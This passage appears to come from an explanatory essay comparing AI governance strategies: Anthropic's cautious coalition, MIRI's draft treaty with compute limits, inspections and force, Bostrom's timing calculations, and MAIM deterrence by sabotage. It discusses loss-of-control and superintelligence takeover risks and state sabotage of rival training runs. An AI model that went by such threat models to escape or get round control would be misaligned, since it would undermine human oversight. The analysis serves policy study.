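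On the second step, Amodei was still asking for a law to limit the pace of development, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). On the third, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker measure than a limit on building AI.

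### Why start with a coalition?

A coalition can begin without a rival's consent. A treaty with China might take years to negotiate, and nobody would have to slow down until both sides signed. But most frontier companies are American, so a single American law could slow the most advanced work in the world. As long as the coalition stayed ahead, the frontier would advance no faster than the coalition's rules allowed.

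A cautious coalition also keeps something to bargain with. If the United States halted first and then asked China to do the same, China would already have what it wanted and could refuse. A coalition that still has the lead and the chips can offer a share of both in return for limits. Anthropic argues that talks with Beijing about safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. But a large lead could have the opposite effect, because a government far behind may see a common limit as a way to keep it behind.

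A cautious coalition appeals to people who worry about both AI and China mainly because it could slow down without falling behind China. Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he also thinks that building it too fast is reckless. A coalition with a large enough lead could avoid both dangers.

A coalition could also change its strategy fairly easily. If China became willing to accept limits, the members could turn their rules into a treaty, and their evaluators would already know how to check compliance. If China was about to overtake them, they could relax the limits and accept more risk. This flexibility makes a coalition attractive to a government that is unsure how hard alignment will be.

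### Anthropic's interest in the rules

Anthropic would profit from a common speed limit as well as from export controls, because the limit would make it harder for other companies to overtake it. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". The column argues that a large company can easily afford audits but a start-up cannot.

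The proposals' details answer some of this criticism. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law that Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to developers that train very large models and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover Anthropic but exempt most start-ups. Townhall also complains that the September essay leaves out companies' liability for harm, which would cost Anthropic money. In November Amodei said that new rules should not weaken companies' existing liability.

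Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes what Anthropic promises from what it demands. Its promise to let evaluators in is credible because keeping it means spending money and giving up secrecy and freedom to manage. Its demand for limits on the pace of development is weaker evidence of good faith, since those limits would also bind its competitors.

The evaluators' independence is harder to establish. METR, a research group Amodei gives as an example, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator that depends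 on such a fee has a reason to be lenient. Companies can currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's proposed law would create a system for rating and assigning them, so that companies could not pick the most lenient one.

### Would leaving China out feed the race?

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* soon after Amodei proposed it in 2024. He called the contest for human-level AI a suicide race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but if nobody can control what they are building, both lose. An alliance that tries to win such a race encourages everyone to speed up. Tegmark wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on their own companies out of self-interest, and then press other countries to do the same.

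Amodei's later proposals meet part of this criticism by including tests and a slower pace, but they don't settle whether anyone can control the resulting AI. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and believes companies can build AI safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If alignment takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might, an extra year or two won't be enough.

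Some in China already see the coalition as containment. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, reports that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance. The plan is easy to read this way because Amodei wrote in June that the coalition should make it "less and less attractive" to be outside, and that if some repressive regimes never joined, democracies would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

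Amodei's defenders can reply that China already faces export controls, and that a coalition would at least offer it a way out of them. But to join, China would have to give up AI-powered repression, among other things. That would change how the Communist Party governs, which is a much bigger demand than accepting a safety test. A coalition concerned mainly with accidents and misuse could drop this condition and might recruit China more easily, but it would then be sharing chips with the kind of government Amodei fears most.

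It could also change its tone without giving up much. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an "aggressively adversarial framing" makes good outcomes less likely. The hotline shows that some cooperation is possible while controls are in place, though reporting accidents is a much smaller commitment for either side than slowing down.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects to the exclusion for another reason. An engineered disease would spread to members and non-members alike, so everyone needs to know what is happening in the countries the coalition trusts least. A closed group will struggle to check on those countries, which have little reason to obey rules they had no part in writing. Ryan's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system, which governments designed for rivals as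 well as friends. He wants the United Nations to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI.

Ryan acknowledges that this can be slow. Talks on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start early, while a supporter of the coalition might conclude that willing countries should not wait for everyone else. Governments could do both at once. But if the coalition writes its rules first and invites other countries later, that won't address Ryan's complaint about who gets to write them.

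### When only the careful slow down

A coalition may also put reckless developers in the lead. MIRI's team warns that if only some countries join, the most responsible developers slow down while the most reckless continue. Researchers who dislike the limits can move abroad. Companies inside the coalition may lose customers to cheaper competitors that skip safety work, which gives other companies a reason to lobby against joining. A member could also cheat by moving forbidden research to a country that nobody monitors.

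The team nevertheless thinks that a partial coalition can work if it controls the chips. Outsiders with few chips could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and those chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would forbid their citizens and companies from helping banned projects anywhere in the world. They would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, making them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

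This reply helps Amodei much less than it helps MIRI, whose coalition would include China and halt work on superintelligence. Amodei's coalition would leave out the one country that, according to Anthropic itself, has the money and talent to try to catch up with the leading American AI developers. China already has AI chips, is making more and can rent others abroad, so a shortage would slow it down but not stop it.

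An American slowdown might slow China too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would lose some of that help if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk concludes that with limits on compute or automated research, the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. If American companies kept building at the same speed but released their models later, the gap would probably stay the same and might widen.

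Even on these estimates, the lead is too short for Amodei's plan. He hopes to gain a year or two for alignment research, but China is only about half a year behind, so he wants to slow American companies and tighten the controls on China at the same time. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension here. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, showing Beijing what went wrong at Hugging Face might do more to stop China from sprinting than another export ban would.

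### The antitrust problem

Developers that agree to slow down together may break American law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but if its only purpose is to restrict output, they treat it as illegal whatever its justification. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow down this way, and that even a compelling safety argument would then be unlikely to save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but then any of them could choose to move faster than the others.

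Outside evaluation avoids the problem because each company can let evaluators in without consulting its competitors. For limits on the pace of development, Amodei wants the government to mediate or grant a waiver. He also wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that they need an exemption. He is right that any one company can legally slow down by itself, but it would then fall behind the others, which a coalition is supposed to prevent.

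A law that limited every frontier company would be better than a waiver. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. The law would also cover companies that refused to cooperate, which is why Amodei calls regulation the most effective way to pace the frontier. The law would still have to get through Congress, and probably past a president who has already rejected a slowdown.

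## The case for a global treaty

A cautious coalition leaves some developers outside it who can keep building. Advocates of a global treaty think that just one of them could make everyone else's caution useless, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. In their view, it does not matter who wins the race, because people in the United States and China would be in equal danger if a developer in either country lost control of a superintelligence.

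MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but ignored everyone else, another developer would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, says that trying to stay ahead of China instead would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems.

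A treaty might also appeal to developers who would rather not race. Musk has indicated that he is building superintelligence because he believes others would build it anyway. If every developer thinks this way, they may build something that none of them would have chosen to build if the others had held back. A treaty that bound them all would remove that reason.

However, who wins the race is irrelevant only if the winner can't control the AI. MIRI thinks loss of control is likely, but it argues that a much smaller risk would justify a treaty. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. MIRI points out that nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But if the chance of losing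 control is 10%, there is a 90% chance that somebody keeps it, and who that is matters a great deal. Someone who accepts the 10% figure and fears a Chinese victory as much as Aschenbrenner does might still prefer to race.

### What a treaty could ban

The least demanding treaty would ban only particular uses or capabilities of AI. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. They could also promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Countries would give up little by making such promises, but capabilities are harder to ban than uses because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before a company trains it. By the time tests show that a model can design a biological weapon, the model already exists and a spy can steal it. For this reason, MIRI proposes limiting the computing power used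 in training, although it would prefer to limit capabilities directly.

A halt stops training well before AI becomes dangerous. It can be indefinite, but most of its advocates want to build superintelligence eventually and disagree about when that would be safe. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban until two conditions are met. According to the 2026 conference version of MIRI's paper, these are "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The public could refuse superintelligence even if scientists declared it safe. The conditions do not specify who would measure the consensus, or whether people in every country would have to agree.

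*A Narrow Path*, a plan for policymakers, proposes three phases. Countries would first set up their own laws and institutions, meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then establish international oversight stable enough to last. In the final phase, scientists would learn to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design, so that people could develop much more powerful systems and keep control of them. Governments could start on this plan before a treaty exists, but the 20 years is a target for how long the barriers should last, and the science may not be ready by then.

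MIRI would wait until researchers have built up a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agree on which methods work. It also wants strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. It leaves the exact conditions open, and its draft has no expiry date.

Another group of forecasters and planners proposes slowing AI development without halting it. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* describes the group's "Plan A", which would delay superintelligence until 2040. AI research would become transparent, and many companies and countries could catch up to near the frontier. The aim is to prevent any state from breaking the agreement by suddenly turning a large data centre into a superintelligence project.

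Governments could also end the race by building advanced AI together. This resembles the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes that an international organisation control computing power and that every participating country be able to monitor and halt dangerous work. That might reassure countries that fear the host country would take over the project. But a joint project that builds superintelligence too early is as dangerous as a national one, because an international body knows no more than a company about how to align it. MIRI therefore treats a jointly monitored project as one possible condition for ending a halt, not as a substitute for the halt.

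### How MIRI's agreement would work

MIRI's draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. The table shows the draft's limits and how long clusters of Nvidia's H100 chips would take to reach them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time to reach this amount with 16 chips | With 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
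| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | About a week | Under two minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors approve and monitor the training | About two years | Under three hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | – | – |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned | About ten weeks | About 17 minutes |

The main limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, used about three times as much. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility, where inspectors could check how the cluster's owners used it.

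Limits on computing power fail if researchers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations after three years using about 4 × 10²². Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until they were monitoring home computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

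The draft therefore bans research as well. It would prohibit developing much better ways to train general-purpose AI, or ways to spread training across many small sites outside the monitored facilities. It would also prohibit designing more efficient AI chips or improving how factories make them. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would remain legal. MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to stop progress.

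The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. The council would make decisions by consensus, and any member could veto the technical staff's decisions. The staff's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Training runs in the middle band would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

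These vetoes might persuade the two countries to join, but they would also make cheating easier to hide, because either government could block a surprise inspection of its own data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same training limits but gives power to a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and all the parties, with one vote each, would elect the other ten members. A majority could order an inspection over American or Chinese objections, which is fairer to other countries but gives the United States and China less reason to sign.

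Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing AI services. Companies would still own their chips and could run old models under supervision. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could restrict those connections to prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the main limit in mid-2025. Many of these models have already been published, so the draft restricts further training on them and doesn't try to recall them.

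This part of the plan may already be out of date. MIRI wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to research on superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI systems were helping to build their successors. If he is right, a company could break the research ban by running a model it already had, and inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do. MIRI warned that such monitoring would become harder the longer governments waited, and might become impossible.

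Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chipmaking machines. They could still rent monitored computing power from members, though members could stop this too. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state, so MIRI suggests that Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections without being a party, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

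MIRI offers six stages as one possible route:

1. The two presidents make a joint declaration, and their governments start tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
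6. The world builds superintelligence with the solutions they have found.

The hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to in 2026 belongs to the second stage. Starting with small steps is politically easier, but developers could keep training larger models until the fourth stage. MIRI itself warns that delay makes a halt harder to enforce.

### An alliance against a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Churchill had opposed communism all his life, but he sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. If American and Chinese leaders came to see superintelligence as an enemy that could destroy them both, they might cooperate without trusting or liking each other.

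MIRI thinks the usual comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is not the best way to explain its plan. Non-proliferation tries to keep dangerous technology from the wrong people, but MIRI wants nobody to have superintelligence, including the superpowers. Threats may not deter some powerful people who are strongly attracted by the prize, so treaty members would have to make superintelligence impossible to build. They might also accept high costs, as the United States did when it spent more than 40% of its annual output on the Second World War at its peak. MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

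But in most of MIRI's examples, the enemy had already attacked. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and many governments and companies hope to profit from it. MIRI accepts that the threat may not look clear today and expects it to become clearer. Waiting for that is risky, since MIRI also wants governments to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system.

A wartime alliance usually breaks up once its members have won, but a halt to advanced AI development might have to last for decades. If the halt worked, no disaster would happen, and each new government might find the danger a little harder to believe in.

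### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known, thinks this is a reason not to wait long to build it (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will eventually die of the disease without it.

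In his simplest calculation, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence stopped them from ageing, they might live for another 1,400 years. Suppose that building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

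Most treaty advocates want to delay superintelligence rather than give it up forever, so Bostrom asks how long to wait if safety research gradually reduces the risk. Under most of the assumptions he considers, the best delay is zero or a few years. A long delay is unnecessary if safety research moves very fast and nearly useless if it moves very slowly, so the longest delays make sense when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for.

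If people have an average of 40 years left and a constant chance of dying each year, about 22% of those alive today would die during a ten-year halt to superintelligence development. If building superintelligence now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, even a halt that removed the risk would slightly reduce average life expectancy. If the risk is 50%, the halt is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk to below about 37%. If the risk is 95%, cutting it to 94% is enough. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is.

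They also disagree about whose lives to count. These calculations include only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified if those generations count. In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. His argument therefore shows that people alive today would lose a great deal from a halt, but not that a halt would be unjustified.

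MIRI's draft treaty would limit the losses a little by letting medical AI continue, but MIRI admits that people would still lose other benefits of more capable AI and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

Bostrom and MIRI also disagree about when to pause. Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom would reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would let researchers test the system they were worried about. MIRI would stop earlier because a dangerous model can do harm as soon as someone runs it, and nobody knows which training run will produce one. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

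### The jump after a halt

If a halt stops only training, chips can keep improving. Suppose the world's computing power for AI doubles every year. Without a halt, developers might train models with 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 times today's computing power over five years, and they could test each model before building the next. If governments banned larger training runs for five years and then lifted the ban overnight, the first new model could use 32 times today's computing power. If training methods had also become three times as efficient each year, the jump in effective computing power would be nearly 7,800-fold (32 × 243). Developers would miss any warning signs that might have appeared in the models in between.

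MIRI's restrictions on research and chips would make the jump much smaller. The agreement would ban better chip designs, and the council could limit production to replacing old chips and adding a few more. If total computing power grew by 10% a year and nobody found better training methods, it would be only 1.6 times as high after five years. MIRI proposes the production limit mainly for a different reason, which is to stop a country from leaving the agreement and building superintelligence before others could react.

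Even with no new chips, suddenly lifting the training limit would be dangerous. By MIRI's figures, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out about 250 times the permitted amount of training in a month. Governments would need to raise the limit gradually. If they doubled it every six months, it would rise 256-fold in four years, and they could stop whenever tests went badly. The draft treaty would allow this, since the technical staff can change the limits if neither the United States nor China objects.

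A gradual return works only if the halt ends by agreement, because a country that left to win the race would have no reason to go slowly. The draft would therefore make a departing country give up its chips. MIRI also mentions a stronger safeguard, in which the United States and China could each permanently switch off the other's large clusters.

### Force against a country that refuses

If a country outside the agreement built a large data centre with smuggled chips and ignored sanctions, the draft would let any member, as a last resort, sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the site. Other members would not have to join in, but MIRI says they would have to help or at least not interfere. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

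MIRI would rather state the threat of attack openly than leave it implied. A government that knows the consequences is less likely to start a forbidden project, and written rules give other countries a standard for judging an attack. MIRI's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing its weapons despite sanctions. An air strike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that a treaty should prevent.

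A member could also misuse the right to attack. It would need "credible evidence" of a forbidden project, but it could act on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself. MIRI bases the right on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not obviously one. A country that never signed the agreement would have no reason to accept MIRI's interpretation.

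The treaty's supporters can reply that a race might also end in violence. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for a first strike as one country pulls ahead, and his plan also needs the losers to give up their projects. Under a treaty, members would cut off a country's supply of chips long before they considered bombing it, so few countries would reach the point where bombing was considered.

Threatening force is a good way to enforce the treaty against most countries, but not against the United States or China. Each already has many chips and a nuclear arsenal. If one of them left the agreement and started building superintelligence, the other would have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and joining the race. The treaty would therefore still depend on the two agreeing, though force might make other countries comply while they do.

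## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

MIRI's treaty would allow its members to attack a forbidden AI project as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could restrain states without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Every state knows this, so none of them tries.

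The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

### How the threat would work

A rival would have two reasons to sabotage a superintelligence project. The leading state could dominate the rival if it kept control of its AI, or it could lose control, and the AI might kill people in both countries. A government that feared only one of these outcomes would still want to stop the project, so rivals would not have to agree about how hard alignment is.

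A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project could start by spying to find out what the rival was building. It could then use hackers or insiders to corrupt a training run so that the model turned out badly. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Strategists call such a sequence an escalation ladder. It gives the rival a chance to back down before each new step.

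Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the United States and China are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. They say they are not calling for attacks. They want governments to make the stand-off safer by explaining in advance what would provoke them and by building data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people.

It is hard to tell whether the threat of sabotage already deters governments. If a government isn't attacking its rival's AI projects, the threat may be restraining the rival, or the government may not yet see a project worth attacking. Mazarr's account of the United States and China favours the second explanation. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Neither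 side seems to be holding back for fear of sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer MAIM as an alternative to both a unilateral lead and a moratorium. They think an American bid for a monopoly would fail because China would not wait to be dominated. They reject a moratorium because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would ban, such as hacking. If neither side could verify that the other had stopped, each would suspect secret work and continue its own. They expect states to break any treaty that has no force behind it.

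This is a good argument against a voluntary pause but a weaker one against MIRI's draft treaty, which provides for both inspections and force. The main difference is that MIRI would first try to get the United States and China to agree on what to forbid.

MAIM has two companion policies. The first is nonproliferation, which is needed because threats may not deter a terrorist group that has stolen a model and wants to design a virus. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and make developers build safeguards into their models. The United States and China could each do this out of self-interest while remaining rivals. The second is competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces without trying to dominate everyone else. For example, the United States would make more AI chips at home in case a war cut off supplies from Taiwan.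 But a rival might find it hard to tell competitiveness from a bid for dominance, since the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or train a superintelligence.

### Recognising a bid in time

Deterrence works only if rivals can detect a state's attempt to build dangerous AI and stop it in time. Barnett and Scher use the term "breakout time" for the time a state needs to advance secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. If rivals need four months to notice the attempt and another two to respond, they have six months to spare when breakout takes a year, but they are three months too late if AI systems that automate research cut breakout to three months.

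Frontier training currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a large project fairly visible. But a developer might produce a dangerous capability by giving an existing model a small amount of extra training, which a rival might not notice. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the designers of MAIM underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress reliably.

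Good security weakens deterrence by sabotage. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need enough security to keep out criminals and terrorists, but not enough to keep out a rival government's spies and saboteurs. That is a strange standard for a company. It also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan for a unilateral lead, which depends on keeping Chinese intelligence out.

Even with perfect intelligence, rivals would need to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. Barnett and Scher give the example of a red line at some advanced level of hacking ability. Mazarr doubts that any obvious threshold exists. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. He thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making will benefit less from AI than others because cause and effect are so complicated there. If progress is that gradual, a state could keep taking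 steps that are each too small to justify a war.

If Mazarr is right about the pace, though, sudden dominance is also unlikely, and MAIM is less necessary. MAIM matters most if AI advances suddenly, but rivals would then have the least time to understand what was happening and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that governments will be tempted by sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this temptation into a system of deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to someone who would simply prefer a world without such threats, but it does not help a government decide which training run to attack.

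### Disabling a project without starting a war

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues think the threat is not credible. Hundreds of sites support AI development in both the United States and China, and neither country could hit all of the other's sites without using nuclear weapons. But a saboteur might not need to hit them all. A cyberattack that set the leader back eight months would erase a six-month lead.

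Sabotage is difficult to repeat because each attack reveals a weakness the victim can fix. Barnett and Scher ask whether saboteurs might eventually run out of methods. Their historical examples include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States, so neither case shows that two nuclear-armed great powers could sabotage each other in peacetime without a wider conflict.

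Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming a nuclear war. Neither side had much to gain by striking first under mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state that waits too long may lose its chance to attack, because a rival that reaches superintelligence could block it. Each side therefore has a reason to strike early, on ambiguous evidence. He expects them to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

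Some changes would reduce this danger. Barnett and Scher suggest emergency communication channels and an escalation ladder without sudden jumps in severity, so that a suspicious training run would not lead straight to an air strike. Governments could also limit defences that make sabotage impossible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 similarly restricted missile defences that might have weakened nuclear deterrence. Even so, Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under threats of sabotage as high, the same as for a race led by the US government. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as moderate, because the threats would slow its development. But companies might still rush towards superintelligence for profit, and a rival that feared only military domination might not sabotage them.

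Mazarr would replace MAIM with what he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The US would gather as much intelligence as possible about Chinese progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its infrastructure and society better able to survive attacks and accidents. It would also hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry so that a first strike would not be worthwhile.

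Hiding American data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting, but if China hid its own too, American intelligence would have more trouble finding them and inspectors would have more trouble enforcing a later treaty. Mazarr accepts these risks because he expects a series of serious but limited dangers, such as engineered diseases and cyberattacks, rather than a single moment when one country wins everything.

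### Preventive war and American restraint

Even if the United States rejected MAIM, China might go to war to stop it from pursuing a unilateral lead, whether or not AI could really give the United States decisive superiority. Even private research could cause alarm. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers connected its abilities with American state power.

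In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure rivals without giving up its lead. Under a strategy of restraint, it would commit not to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling", even if AI made that easy. The purpose is to protect the United States from a very damaging war.

The promise is hard to believe. A country that depends on trade and allies today may not need them once it has overwhelming power, so its good behaviour now is little evidence of how it would act then. Its leaders may also change, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once they have that power.

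Patell and Guest study the problem with a simple game in which the rival must decide whether to attack before it knows if the United States is restrained or aggressive. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain 100 points from domination. If it gives up 60 points in a gesture of goodwill, those points are gone whatever it does next, so domination still leaves it 100 points better off than restraint. If it instead promises restraint and would lose 60 points only by breaking that promise, domination still brings a net gain of 40. The promise becomes credible only when the penalty for breaking it is at least 100 points.

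Damage to its reputation probably wouldn't be a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and a dominant United States would have less to fear from other countries. Patell and Guest therefore consider putting American property at risk. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically disable its military data centres if it strikes first. The technology for these weapons and systems is speculative, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such measures today.

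More modest steps are available sooner. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide their models' behaviour. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and the Pentagon could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would have to cover short operations. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might take much less time. Some of these measures could also backfire, since other countries might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the United States was about to have them.

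Real governments are uncertain whether the United States would gain overwhelming power and use it, so these steps could reassure them. None of the steps would satisfy a rival that was certain of both. Suppose a rival counts war as a loss of 60 points and being dominated as a loss of 100, so that it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 60%. It believes there is a 90% chance that AI can provide such power, a 90% chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would use it. The chance of domination is then about 65%, so the rival attacks. If American restraint lowers the last figure to 60%, the chance of domination falls to about 49% and the rival holds back. It has even less reason to attack if it doubts that a war would stop the project.

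Hendrycks and Khoja say that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust. It would be easier to build early, while China is still uncertain about American power, than at the late stage when Aschenbrenner would make his offer.

### From sabotage to a treaty

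Threats of sabotage could lead to an agreement because the same measures would make both more reliable. Barnett and Scher suggest that rivals could track all AI chips and ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. They could let each other monitor AI work, much as the Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly over one another's territory to check on military activity. To lengthen breakout time, they could dismantle some data centres, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap ships. They might also have to delete models that can automate AI research, although proving that no copies remained would be difficult. Countries that did all this would have much of what they needed to enforce a halt.

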